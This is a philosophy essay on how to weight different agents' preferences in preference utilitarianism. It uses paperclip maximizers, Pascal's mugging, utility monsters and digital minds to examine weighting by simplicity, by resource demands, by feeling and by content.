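A working paperclip factory would provide far more than 20 bits of evidence, because almost no random arrangement of parts makes paperclips. A goal that takes longer to describe needs more evidence, but the structure of a human brain also provides a great deal. The advantage of simplicity therefore matters mainly for borderline cases such as thermostats and chemical bonds, which probably don't care at all.

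Other features of the formula probably matter much more. The formula sums over every structure at every moment, so it counts a brain again at each time step, and it also counts the same brain minus one cell as a separate structure. Long-lived agents and agents made of many cells therefore enter the sum far more often than others, whatever they want.

The arbitrary units of utility cause an even larger distortion. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem but sets it aside. A simplicity prior makes it worse, though this argument is again a reconstruction. Adding `*10**100` to the end of a program multiplies every utility by 10¹⁰⁰ without changing the preferences, so the new function fits the structure as well as the old one. The eight extra characters take 64 bits and reduce the prior by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is trivial compared with 10¹⁰⁰. Inflated versions of each goal would dominate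 the sum, and there is no largest one. Oesterheld notes that utilities between 0 and 1 would avoid infinite values. Such a limit would also solve this problem, but it would then largely determine how much each agent counts.

### Weighting people by description length

A puzzle called Pascal's mugging also depends on the fact that very large numbers can have short descriptions. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one fewer arrow, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Because a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, a simplicity prior makes the threat improbable, but not nearly improbable enough to offset the number of victims.

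One participant in an online discussion of the puzzle proposed weighting people as well as hypotheses. A person's description length is the length of the program that generates the person's universe plus the information needed to find the person in it. Each extra bit halves the person's weight. The weights of everyone in a universe add up to no more than that universe's prior probability, so the mugger can't outweigh everything else by threatening more people. A related theory, UDASSA (short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"), treats these weights as the probabilities of finding oneself to be each person.

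This proposal assigns weights to people, and what a person wants usually doesn't affect the weight they get. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so picking out one of them takes about 266 bits, on top of the program for the universe that everyone shares. Writing out a human mind neuron by neuron would take vastly more. The shortest description of a human is therefore probably a location, which is no longer for someone with complicated wishes than for someone with simple ones. Someone else suggested that the proposal would pressure agents to simplify their preferences. That could be true of very simple minds, if writing out the mind took fewer bits than locating it.

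The proposal is most appealing in infinite worlds, where adding up welfare can fail to give a definite total. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of +2 and infinitely many have −1. If we alternate between the two groups, the running total grows without limit. If we count three people at −1 after each person at +2, it falls without limit. If we count two, it cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. This is also awkward for anyone who prefers utilitarianism for its simplicity, because "add up everyone's welfare" isn't a complete rule in such a world.

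Weights can fix this. Imagine an infinite row of rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one person in each. To name a room, a program needs the binary digits of its number and a way to tell where the number ends. One standard code does this by putting *k* − 1 zeros in front of a number with *k* digits, which takes 2*k* − 1 bits in all. Room 1 takes one bit and gets a weight of 1/2. Rooms 2 and 3 take three bits and get 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 take five bits and get 1/32 each. These groups have total weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the pattern continues, so the whole row weighs exactly 1. (Halving the weight only once per extra digit would make the sum infinite, because each extra digit also doubles the number of rooms, so every group would weigh the same.) If everyone has a welfare of 1, the weighted total is 1, and if everyone has 2, it is 2. As long as welfare has an upper and a lower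 limit, the order in which people are counted doesn't affect the total.

Without such limits, the fix fails. If the occupant of each room has a welfare of 1 divided by the room's weight, every room adds 1 to the total, so the total is infinite again. It is still infinite if everyone's welfare is a million times higher, so we can't use the theory to show that this is an improvement. Defenders could reply that we should weigh momentary experiences instead of lives, and that a single moment can't contain unlimited pleasure. That limit on pleasure may exist, but the weights give us no reason to believe it does.

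The weights also make people's locations matter. Moving four happy people from rooms 100 to 103 into rooms 1 to 4 multiplies the value of their welfare by 1,600, even if nobody else exists and none of them notices a difference. If the occupants of rooms 1 and 2 have a welfare of +1 and everyone in the infinitely many other rooms has −1, the total is 5/8 − 3/8, so the world is good on balance. A gentler discount would change the figures but not the pattern.

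Defenders can respond that every theory has to give up something in infinite worlds. Suppose every fourth person in an infinite population has a good life, and we could extend this to every second person without making anyone worse off. That seems a clear improvement. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many others, so we can match each person in one world with an equally well-off person in the other. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the two worlds are equally good. A theory therefore has to reject either that principle or the principle that helping some people without harming anyone makes a world better. Weighting people by description length rejects the first, but it does so even in finite worlds, where the two principles don't conflict. A rival approach, which compares the welfare inside ever larger regions of space, also counts moving happy planets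 closer together as an improvement, but only when there are infinitely many of them.

In the discussion of Pascal's mugging, a critic asked whether his value shrinks as the universe expands and he becomes harder to locate. The proposer replied that everyone's value shrinks by the same factor, so this doesn't affect any choice. The critic also asked whether he would become more valuable if he built a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him. The proposer admitted that this was a more serious problem, but noted that the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much. This helps with choices between neighbours, but a city with an arrow would still gain an advantage over a city without one. A similar problem is that earlier moments probably have shorter descriptions, so people who live earlier would matter more.

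The proposer shared some of these doubts. He relied mainly on a mathematical argument that, without some discount, small probabilities multiplied by vast numbers of people don't add up to anything finite, so the only question is which discount to use. This shows that unlimited sums need some restriction, but not that the restriction should follow description length, since an upper limit on the total value of any outcome would also keep the sums finite.

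### The arithmetic of copies

If a universe contains *N* copies of a person, a program can find one of them by generating the universe, searching for every match and selecting one by its number, such as the 317th. Selecting one of *N* items takes about log₂ *N* bits. Each copy therefore has about 1/*N* of the weight that a single copy would have, and all *N* together weigh about as much as one. With 1,024 copies, each needs 10 extra bits and has 1/1,024 of the weight. If 1,023 of them are in pain, adding the last one's pain hardly changes the total.

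This may seem reasonable for exact copies, but the search could just as well be for any human being. Selecting one of eight billion people takes about 33 bits, so humanity would weigh about as much as one person would if no one else existed.

A philosopher who had written about infinities in ethics replied to the proposer that in a simple universe with two very similar observers, each should have a probability of 1/2 of being either one, yet it seems that each should have a moral weight of 1. He asked whether the proposal was a form of average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare. Alternatively, it might require the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for universes with more observers.

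The proposer accepted the self-indication assumption in a limited form. If one universe has one observer, another has two, and all three observers have equal description lengths, the probability of being in the second universe is 2/3. But even infinitely many observers can't have a total weight greater than that of their universe. He also argued for using the same numbers as probabilities and as moral weights. People who didn't yet know who they would be, but knew their chances of being each person, would want each person's interests to count in proportion to the chance of being that person. However, someone who is certain to be one of the people in a universe has reason to care how well off they are likely to be, and no obvious reason to care how many others there are, so this argument leads back towards the average.

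Whether the three observers could have equal description lengths depends on whether the program searches for them or uses their positions. Giving a position among 10⁸⁰ atoms takes 266 bits however many people there are, so two people would weigh twice as much as one. Searching for humans and then selecting one takes 33 bits plus the length of a program that recognises humans. The search is shorter only if that program takes fewer than about 233 bits, which seems unlikely. In a much larger universe, positions would take more bits and the search could easily be shorter. Under the proposal, people would then count roughly as they do under total utilitarianism in a small universe and under average utilitarianism in a large one. The size at which this switched would depend on how many bits it takes to recognise a human.

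When the search is the shorter method, this weighting offers some protection against agents who copy themselves to gain influence. A paperclip maximizer might make a million copies of itself to make its preference count a million times. Each copy would take about 20 more bits to specify, so it would weigh about a millionth as much as the original, and the million together would weigh about what the original did. But for the same reason, the preferences of a million sick children who all want to recover would together weigh about as much as one child's.

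## Whether wanting more counts for more or for less

Some people find it natural to give larger preferences more weight, because an agent who wants a million paperclips can lose far more of what it wants than an agent who wants one. A paperclip maximizer would then have less need to copy itself, since its one preference would already count for more. Others feel that someone who asks for very little should get it before anyone else gets a great deal.

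### Size as a reason for more weight

A commenter in an online debate accepted that a preference utilitarian should find some good in a universe of paperclips, since the maximizer that made them got what it wanted. But the commenter thought this good would be tiny compared with what the universe could otherwise hold. Simple machinery could do nearly all the work, so there might be very few agents to satisfy, and the maximizer might build other agents as tools and leave their preferences unmet. The commenter added that artificial agents could differ in how "big" their preferences are, but didn't say what makes one preference bigger than another.

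The most literal reading (a reconstruction) is that a preference's weight is proportional to the amount of resources needed to satisfy it. If a preference that takes ten times as much steel has ten times the weight, then every gram of material does the same amount of good wherever it goes, as long as somebody wanted it there. This has the strange result that a gram of medicine for a sick child would do no more good than a gram of wire for the maximizer. The commenter mentioned a very similar view, on which it is enough that resources get used and that somebody wanted the use, and said that only this view would make a preference utilitarian indifferent between very different futures. The commenter noted that even using the resources wouldn't matter on that view, because someone surely wants the universe left in its natural state.

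The literal rule also makes weight depend on technology. If engineers find a way to make paperclips with half the steel, an agent who wants a million paperclips needs half as much steel. Its preference would then lose half its weight, even though what it wants has not changed.

A better version of the view is based on what the agent stands to gain rather than on steel. The maximizer's utility rises with every extra paperclip, while the utility of the agent who wants at least one paperclip stops rising after the first. But whether the maximizer's millionth paperclip matters as much as the other agent's first still depends on how their utilities are normalised.

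Suppose we settle on an exchange rate that is very unfavourable to the maximizer, so that fully satisfying one human being counts for as much as a trillion paperclips. The Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁷ grams of iron. Made into one-gram paperclips, it would count for as much as 2 × 10¹⁵ satisfied humans, or about 250,000 times the present population. If the only options were to keep the planet as it is or to turn all its iron into paperclips, making the paperclips would count for far more. A harsher rate would only postpone the problem until the maximizer had access to more planets.

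### The utility monster

Robert Nozick raised the general form of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that we all sacrifice ourselves to such a monster, and Nozick considered this unacceptable.

His monster is less like the maximizer than it first appears. It is a monster because it gains so much from each unit of resources, and it might not need many units. Such a creature could gain more from one apple than a thousand people would gain from a thousand apples, and then want nothing else. The maximizer gains almost nothing from each gram but never has enough. If a trillion paperclips count as much as one satisfied human, a person who can live a fully satisfying life on less than a million tonnes of iron has a better claim to that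 iron than the maximizer does. The maximizer wins only when we have to choose between all and nothing, or when it competes for iron that people would hardly use.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They avoid the word "monster" because they think it could offend beings with unusually great needs or unusually good lives. They distinguish a super-beneficiary from a "super-patient", whose interests deserve more consideration because the being has a higher moral status, even if its interests are no stronger than ours. The maximizer need not be either, because an unlimited goal doesn't make it efficient at turning resources into well-being or give it a higher moral status.

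On theories that identify well-being with preference satisfaction, Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to make a super-beneficiary. One is to give a digital mind superhumanly strong preferences, which they find problematic because it again requires a common scale. The other is to give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button at least once. The second way is conceptually simple, so the easiest super-beneficiary to design on these theories is an agent that wants almost nothing.

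Some philosophers would call such preferences unreasonable and exclude them. A standard example is a man obsessed with counting every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Others count a preference only if the agent endorses it, or only if it comes with feelings such as joy or stress. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these conditions would exclude much. Humans want love, knowledge, company and achievement, and a digital mind could want close analogues of all these and get them in virtual reality with few resources.

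A single mind that wants fourteen stars has one satisfied preference, and nothing in the example gives that preference more weight than anyone else's. Such minds would outweigh us only if there were a great many of them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the weight of one mind's preferences with the number of minds. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first reason they give for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds can reproduce quickly and may come to outnumber us. The objection is fair as far as the definition goes. Shulman and Bostrom do cite Derek Parfit's remark that a huge population can produce the same conclusions as a single life of unimaginable value, but a large population whose members each have ordinary weight is no evidence that any one preference can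 have extraordinary weight.

The monster counts against the view that larger preferences weigh more only as far as we trust our horror at it. That horror isn't impartial, since we are the ones it would eat. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of super-beneficiaries could be a moral catastrophe. They also argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty, because on most reasonable views a being that benefits far more than we do would have a stronger claim to public aid and natural resources. This defence covers beings with great needs or great joys, but not an agent whose claim is large only because its goal has no upper limit. If size alone added weight, an agent who wanted at least one paperclip could multiply its claim on everyone else just by wanting as many as possible instead.

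### Modest demands

The opposite view, that modest demands deserve priority, could mean that they weigh more or only that they use fewer resources. Suppose again that there is enough steel for exactly 1,000,000 items. One agent wants a paperclip. Another wants a chain of 1,000,000 staples and considers any shorter chain worthless. Each preference has a weight of 1. We can satisfy only one of them, and either choice gives a total of 1. Making the paperclip leaves steel for another 999,999 items, but if nobody wants anything else, the leftover steel adds nothing.

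Suppose a third agent wants one drawing pin, also with a weight of 1. The paperclip and the pin together give a total of 2, and the chain still gives 1. The chain matters as much as before, but making it now means giving up both the paperclip and the pin. The amount of steel it needs affects the result only because that steel could be used for other things.

Even then, preferences that need little steel don't always take priority. Without the pin, if the paperclip has weight 2 and the chain has weight 3, the paperclip does far more good per gram, but the chain does more good in total. Starting with the wants that need the least steel is a good rule of thumb when many wants compete for the same steel, but a bad one when a few large wants could use steel that would otherwise go to waste.

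Someone who believes that modesty adds weight should prefer the paperclip even in the original case, where the totals tie and the spare steel is useless. Many people probably would prefer it, but perhaps for other reasons. They may still be assuming that spare steel is useful, or they may be thinking of fair shares. If each agent has a right to half the steel, the modest agent can make its paperclip from its own half, while the other would have to take the modest agent's half as well. That is a reason to favour the modest agent, but it comes from a view about who owns the steel, and both preferences can still have the same weight.

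There are also reasons not to give a preference less weight because it takes more resources to satisfy. Large preferences aren't always greedy. A woman may want a luxury cruise, but want far more strongly for humanity to build a good society that she won't live to see. The good society would take vastly more resources. If that reduced the weight of her wish for it, her wish for the cruise could count for more, even though her wish for the good society is stronger and less selfish.

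Giving a preference less weight because it takes more resources to satisfy would also count those resources twice. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life matters equally to all of them, the digital minds already have a claim to that energy 120 times as strong as the human's. Giving the human's wish to live less weight because it takes more energy to satisfy would penalise the human a second time.

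The resources a preference requires can also be a poor guide to how much other people lose when it is satisfied. Dorothy, who wants no domino towers to exist, needs no materials, because the dominoes can stay in their box. But satisfying her would deprive Chris of everything he cares about. Similarly, an agent who wanted there to be no staples anywhere would need no steel, but satisfying that preference would leave anyone who wanted staples with none.

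### Expensive tastes

Political philosophers have debated the related question of whether people whose wants cost more are owed more resources. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin used this question to attack the idea that justice requires making everyone equally well off. In one of his examples, Louis lives in a society that has achieved equality of welfare. He deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, and is then worse off than everyone else unless he gets more money. Equality of welfare seems to imply that the others must pay for his taste.

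Suppose there is enough steel for 1,000 items. A modest agent needs 250 of them to be fully satisfied, and a demanding agent needs all 1,000. Each agent's satisfaction rises steadily with its share, and full satisfaction counts equally for both. Three rules for dividing the steel give different results.

| Rule | Modest agent | Costly agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | 200 items, 80% satisfied | 800 items, 80% satisfied |
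| Greatest total satisfaction | 250 items, 100% satisfied | 750 items, 75% satisfied |
| Equal shares | 500 items, 100% satisfied, 250 to spare | 500 items, 50% satisfied |

Equalizing satisfaction gives the costly agent the most steel, because that agent needs more to reach the same level. Maximizing total satisfaction favours the modest agent, whose satisfaction rises four times as much with each item. If the modest agent in the last row gives away the 250 items it can't use, the result is the same as in the second row. Since both preferences have the same weight throughout, a person can hold that wants that take more steel to satisfy deserve more of it, or less, without believing that they matter more or less.

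Dworkin favoured equal resources. He imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid. The price of anything then reflects how much the others want it. Someone with expensive tastes ends up less satisfied, but has had a fair share and has no complaint. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he thought were more like handicaps than ordinary tastes.

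Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen both replied in 1989 that what matters is whether people could have avoided their expensive tastes. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson argued that people should have equal opportunities to be well off. Louis had his opportunity and gave it up, so nobody owes him anything more. But someone who grew up with an expensive taste through no fault of his own never had the same opportunity as others. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen compared Fred, who loves fishing, with Paul, who loves photography, which costs more. If Paul can't help loving photography and hating fishing, Cohen thought, he has a fair claim to a subsidy. Dworkin would refuse it because Paul is glad to love photography.

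None of them was writing about artificial agents, so applying their views to the maximizer is an extrapolation. The maximizer didn't choose its goal, so by the standard Arneson and Cohen share, it looks more like Paul than Louis and might be owed extra steel for its expensive taste. By Dworkin's standard, it is owed nothing extra, because it doesn't want to stop wanting paperclips.

Responsibility could also fall on whoever designed the maximizer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could produce babies every few minutes, governments might make prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, and that similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. A designer who gives an agent a goal that takes many resources to satisfy could face the same requirement. This would settle who must provide the resources, but it wouldn't show that the agent's preference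 counts for less once the agent exists.

In a world full of digital minds, humans would have comparatively expensive tastes. Shulman and Bostrom defend some protection for humans by comparing it to the common view that supporting the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family is acceptable despite the cost.

### When both can have nearly everything

The conflict in the table is sharp because steel is scarce. The costly agent there could be a maximizer if we count having all the existing steel as full satisfaction. With enough steel for 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the modest agent still needs only 250. That leaves the maximizer 9,750, or 97.5% of the most it could have. With enough for a million, the maximizer could have 99.975%. In general, if satisfying a satiable preference takes *c* units out of a supply of *R*, the maximizer loses a fraction *c*/*R* of its best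 outcome, and this fraction shrinks as the supply grows.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to humans and super-beneficiaries. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a total utilitarian would find the result about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world so rich that 0.01% would be far more than humanity has now, so ordinary humans might find the same split more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves.

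Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the idea to conflicts between moral views in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine. Trade could produce this division even if one group started with very little. They compare this with a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He owns a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money.

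Where this kind of division is possible, the exact weights matter much less. In the steel case with staples, the agent who wants one paperclip is asking for a millionth of what the staple agent wants. If we measure each agent's satisfaction from its worst outcome to its best, we should make the paperclip unless the paperclip agent's preference weighs less than a millionth as much as the staple agent's. Someone who thinks simple preferences weigh more and someone who thinks they weigh less could easily agree on that.

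Two unlimited preferences are much harder to reconcile. If one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples, every gram used for one is lost to the other, so an even split leaves each with half of what it could have had. Forethought considers large mutual gains especially unlikely between such views. The exception is what the essay calls a hybrid good, which serves both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But similar views can be harder to combine than different ones. If Annie and Bob each value the worship of a different god above everything else, neither can gain much from the other, and each might do better by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

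Preferences may also stop being satiable as people get richer. Once someone has the comfortable house she wanted most, her remaining wants may be for things she could always use more of. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a bargain struck now could therefore turn out very differently from one struck among people who are already very rich. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90% would be too optimistic if great wealth changed human preferences in this way.

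Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into the issue, but they think even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could, on many moral views, destroy most of the value of the future.

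One such view counts goods and bads separately. Suppose someone wants one flourishing city to exist and also wants there to be no torture anywhere. The first wish is easy to satisfy, and the more galaxies there are, the smaller the fraction of them it requires. The second becomes harder to satisfy as other agents acquire more galaxies, since any of them might contain torture. Giving this person a small share of the universe therefore satisfies only her first wish. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a related criticism of a companion essay by the same two authors, which models the value of the future as a product of factors between zero and one and so leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The criticism doesn't address compromise directly, but it applies to any calculation that treats the other side's share as merely wasted.

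Compromise also requires that agents with unusual preferences have something to bargain with and permission to use it. If a few people hold all the power, most moral views may have nobody to represent them. And if a majority can ban whatever it doesn't value, it may forbid things it could have allowed with almost no loss to itself.

### Wanting little and using much

An agent who wants only one paperclip might still try to take all the steel. Suppose each paperclip has a 10% chance of rusting away, independently of the others. The chance of ending up with none is 10% if the agent makes one paperclip, 1% if it makes two and 0.1% if it makes three. The chance never reaches zero, so an agent that cares about nothing else always has a reason to make another. If this agent controlled the steel, it would make a million paperclips, much as an agent that wanted as many as possible would. It would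 also use further resources on guards, rust inspections and a vault.

The two agents differ in how much they lose by sharing. If each agent's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally, each staple is worth one millionth to the staple agent. The first paperclip raises the other agent's chance of success by 90 percentage points, and the second raises it by 9. The sixth still adds 9 millionths, more than the staple it replaces, but the seventh adds only 0.9 millionths. The best division is therefore six paperclips and 999,994 staples. The paperclip agent would still prefer to have the rest of the steel, but without it the chance of ending up with no paperclip is only one in a million.

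## The view that neither complexity nor scale gives a preference weight

If the agent who wants one paperclip and the agent who wants as many staples as possible were both machines that feel nothing, many people would stop caring how the two divide the steel. For them, the weight of a preference doesn't depend on how simple it is or how many resources it would take to satisfy. Some think it depends on whether the agent has feelings, and others on what the agent wants. A more radical possibility is that preferences have no weight apart from the values of whoever is comparing them.

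### Feeling as the source of weight

Suppose a paperclip maximizer lies awake at night, hoping for more paperclips and picturing them. Most of us would probably be happy to make it a few, even if it would never find out. A second maximizer has no hopes and is just a mobile factory whose clever software turns whatever it owns into paperclips. It respects property rights, so nobody has reason to fear it. Its goal is as simple as the first one's and takes just as much steel, but it is much harder to sympathise with.

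If preferences get their weight from feelings, we should expect that complexity doesn't give a preference weight. Scale doesn't either, since how strongly an agent feels needn't depend on how much it wants.

It is less clear why feelings should be necessary. If the factory really has a preference, we might expect it to matter simply because it is a preference. By insisting on consciousness, we may just be favouring whatever triggers human sympathy. But counting the factory's preference also has awkward consequences. If something has a preference whenever assigning it one helps predict its behaviour, then thermostats, viruses, corporations, religions and forest fires may all have preferences.

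There may be a principled reason to require consciousness. A conscious being has a point of view that we can imagine occupying, and perhaps nothing is at stake for a being that never finds anything good or bad. The philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines a being that pursues goals without being invested in them. It wins at chess joylessly, as the computer Deep Blue did, and doesn't mind losing, so it is hard to see what it gains by winning.

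However, things might matter to a being that has no such feelings. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses "Vulcans", conscious beings who never feel pleasure or pain. A Vulcan could still sincerely believe that finishing a proof was important, and ask us for help. So we have to decide whether a preference needs consciousness of any kind, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, or a conscious judgment that something matters in order to have weight. A Vulcan who judged paperclips to be important would meet the first and third conditions but not the second.

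### The Golden Rule

Tomasik appeals to the Golden Rule to argue for counting agents without feelings. He would want another agent to do what he cares about most rather than whatever made him happiest, because an agent aiming only at his happiness might erase his concern about suffering and fill him with drugs. So if another organism cares about something unrelated to pleasure, he thinks we should help it get that. A friend objected that something that produces no feeling seems no more valuable than a rock. Tomasik replied that it is valuable to the other agent, even if not to the friend.

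The friend could respond that nothing is valuable "to" an agent without a point of view. The Golden Rule asks us to imagine being in the other's position, and if the factory experiences nothing, there may be no position to imagine. Tomasik is more inclined to care about unconscious aliens than about corporations, although both pursue goals, and he suspects this is because he can more easily imagine being an alien. His example of aliens who want digits of pi doesn't answer this objection, because he stipulates that they are conscious.

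A better argument for his position comes from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Such pain doesn't seem very bad to Tomasik, which suggests that ordinary pain is bad partly because the sufferer wants it to stop. If feelings matter because of the preferences they contain, it would be odd for preferences to matter only because of feelings. Still, someone in ordinary pain also feels the wish for it to stop, so asymbolia is compatible with the view that weight requires both a preference and a feeling.

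The disagreement may have few practical consequences if intelligent agents are always conscious. Tomasik cites Murray Shanahan, who argues that an animal needs many brain regions to work together when it faces something new, and that this cooperation makes it conscious. If so, a sufficiently resourceful paperclip factory might be conscious. But Tomasik also cites Jürgen Schmidhuber, who describes theoretically optimal problem solvers that don't need anything like an explicit concept of consciousness.

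In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith is also open to respecting agents that aren't conscious. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness can support all the moral weight people put on it. He imagines aliens who decide that human beings aren't "schmonscious" because our introspection lacks some feature that theirs has. We would hope they respected us anyway. He admits that if consciousness isn't the test, we need another way to explain why we may eat apples but not babies. He tentatively suggests considering how much of an agent something is, how sophisticated its thinking is, and whether it would have been a good cooperation partner in other circumstances.

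Defenders of complexity could reply that sophisticated thinking is a kind of complexity. (This reply and later ones on behalf of complexity or simplicity are reconstructions.) They could add that we also need a way to measure consciousness, unless every conscious preference counts equally. One candidate is attention, since a strong desire holds an agent's attention. But a very small mind might give all its attention to wanting a crumb, and no desire could outweigh that one if we measure the share of attention a desire takes up. Measuring the total amount of attention instead gives larger minds an advantage, and the complexity of the mind matters again.

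Defenders of simplicity could try to avoid appealing to consciousness by using Oesterheld's method. Under that method, there would be much stronger evidence of a goal in a paperclip factory than in a forest fire. But someone who thinks that only feelings matter will deny that this evidence shows how much the factory's goal should count.

### Worthless preferences

Perhaps the weight of a preference depends on its content. Suppose a man wants there to be an even number of tennis balls in a faraway box and will never learn how many it holds. Some philosophers call this preference worthless, like another man's wish to count blades of grass, and doubt that satisfying either makes anyone's life better.

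The philosopher Tim Scanlon holds a view that would explain this doubt. As the economist John Harsanyi describes it in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Scanlon thinks that a person's well-being depends on "substantive goods", such as friendship and knowledge. On this view, we want these things because they are already good. An even number of tennis balls presumably isn't a substantive good, even if someone wants it.

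Harsanyi thinks Scanlon has this backwards. He argues that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who didn't want company, even if they understood that friends could be useful. If he is right, human indifference to paperclips is no evidence that paperclips are worthless to a maximizer, though Harsanyi doesn't discuss artificial agents.

Harsanyi does exclude some preferences. A man with pneumonia may ask for one medicine without realising that only another would cure him. Harsanyi would count the preference the man would have if he knew the facts. He also refuses to count "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a fashionable taste that someone pretends to have until he believes he has it. The man who counts grass may be like the compulsive hand-washer. But if he still wants to count grass after thinking carefully about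 the facts, Harsanyi seems committed to counting his preference. Harsanyi would also count the preference of Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly.

Harsanyi's tests are about how someone came to have a preference and whether it would survive better information. They don't exclude a wish merely because its object seems silly, so the maximizer's preference passes as long as it doesn't rest on a mistake.

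Our reactions to worthless preferences are also hard to interpret. If we picture the man praying and weeping over his tennis balls, most of us would gladly add one to the box. But a tennis ball costs almost nothing, so this doesn't show that we give his preference much weight. A better test is whether we would spend a year's wages on travelling to the box. And if we help because of his tears, we are responding to his feelings, and the content of his preference makes little difference.

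### Sadistic preferences

Sadistic preferences are a harder case, because satisfying them hurts someone. Suppose a sadist on a distant planet wants a person to suffer in a certain patch of desert, but will never know whether it happens. His wish may count for much less than the victim's wish not to suffer. But if it has a thousandth of the weight, 1,001 sadists with the same wish outweigh the victim. Weighting by complexity or scale is unlikely to prevent this, since the sadist's and victim's wishes have similar description lengths and the patch of desert is small.

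The best-known solution is Harsanyi's. In a 1977 article, he argued that utilitarians should exclude all clearly antisocial preferences, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi still counted the sadist as a member of the moral community, excluding only the hostile part of his personality.

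Harsanyi later favoured a broader rule that excludes all preferences about how other people fare, including kind ones. Otherwise, someone with many well-wishers would count for more than someone with few. This rule has the advantage that nobody has to judge which preferences are wicked. It also has a cost, because parents' hopes for their children would drop out of the sum along with the sadists' wishes. (The children's own interests would still count.)

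Neither rule excludes the paperclip maximizer's preference, because the maximizer bears no malice towards anyone and has no wishes about how anyone fares. It might take the iron from our blood, but only to make paperclips.

Harsanyi's exclusion also raises the question of who decides which preferences to leave out. Suppose the distant agents want the patch of desert turned into paperclips, and a single conservationist wants it left as sand. If we record only how strongly each agent wants each outcome, the conservationist's position can look exactly like the victim's. Yet many people would let the majority have paperclips but not torture. The difference comes from their own view that suffering is especially bad, and preference utilitarianism was attractive partly because it seemed to spare them from imposing such views on others. Harsanyi could reply that utilitarians exclude sadism because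 they act out of goodwill, but that gives the sadists no reason to agree.

Tomasik considers a way to reject some terrible preferences on the agent's own terms. He imagines a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured, and whose desire grows stronger during the torture. Perhaps the emotional part of its brain sends a signal against the torture, but the signal is reversed on its way to the part that controls behaviour. Tomasik compares a decision to an election, and in that comparison the reversal would be a rigged vote, so we should side with the parts of the brain that want the torture to stop. But this method works only when an agent's preference conflicts with its own feelings, and the sadists may have no such conflict.

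Someone who favours complexity might object that weighing preferences by their content requires a measure too. Even if we exclude sadism and agree that counting grass matters less than writing a novel, we still don't know whether it matters half as much or a thousandth as much. Description length would at least give a number that didn't depend on our tastes. But the thousand coin tosses suggest that this number wouldn't measure what people mean when they call a preference worthless.

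A defender of simplicity might object to any exclusions, since "all preferences count" is a shorter theory than "all preferences count except malicious ones". Most people would accept a slightly longer theory to avoid giving weight to sadistic preferences.

### Weights that depend on the evaluator

If there are no neutral weights to discover, it is less surprising that a neutral reason to exclude sadism is hard to find. Subjectivism is the view that what someone has reason to do depends on their own values, or on the values they would have after careful reflection. Many subjectivists add that reflection wouldn't lead everyone to the same values. A paperclip maximizer could learn everything about human life, think about it for a million years, and still want only paperclips, and subjectivists deny that it would be making a mistake.

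Subjectivists can say the same about weights, though applying their view to simplicity and scale is a reconstruction. On their view, someone who believes that simple preferences deserve more weight is expressing something she cares about, just as the maximizer does when it makes paperclips. She can act on this preference and try to persuade others to share it, but she can't claim that people who favour complex preferences have overlooked a fact. The same applies to people who say that only conscious or worthwhile preferences count.

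We might hope to avoid choosing weights ourselves by giving everyone what they want. Suppose we can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. A hedonistic utilitarian chooses the first option because it produces more total pleasure. But if Bob cares mainly about Sally's pleasure, he and Sally may both want the second, and then only the hedonist prefers the first. A preference utilitarian could give them the second.

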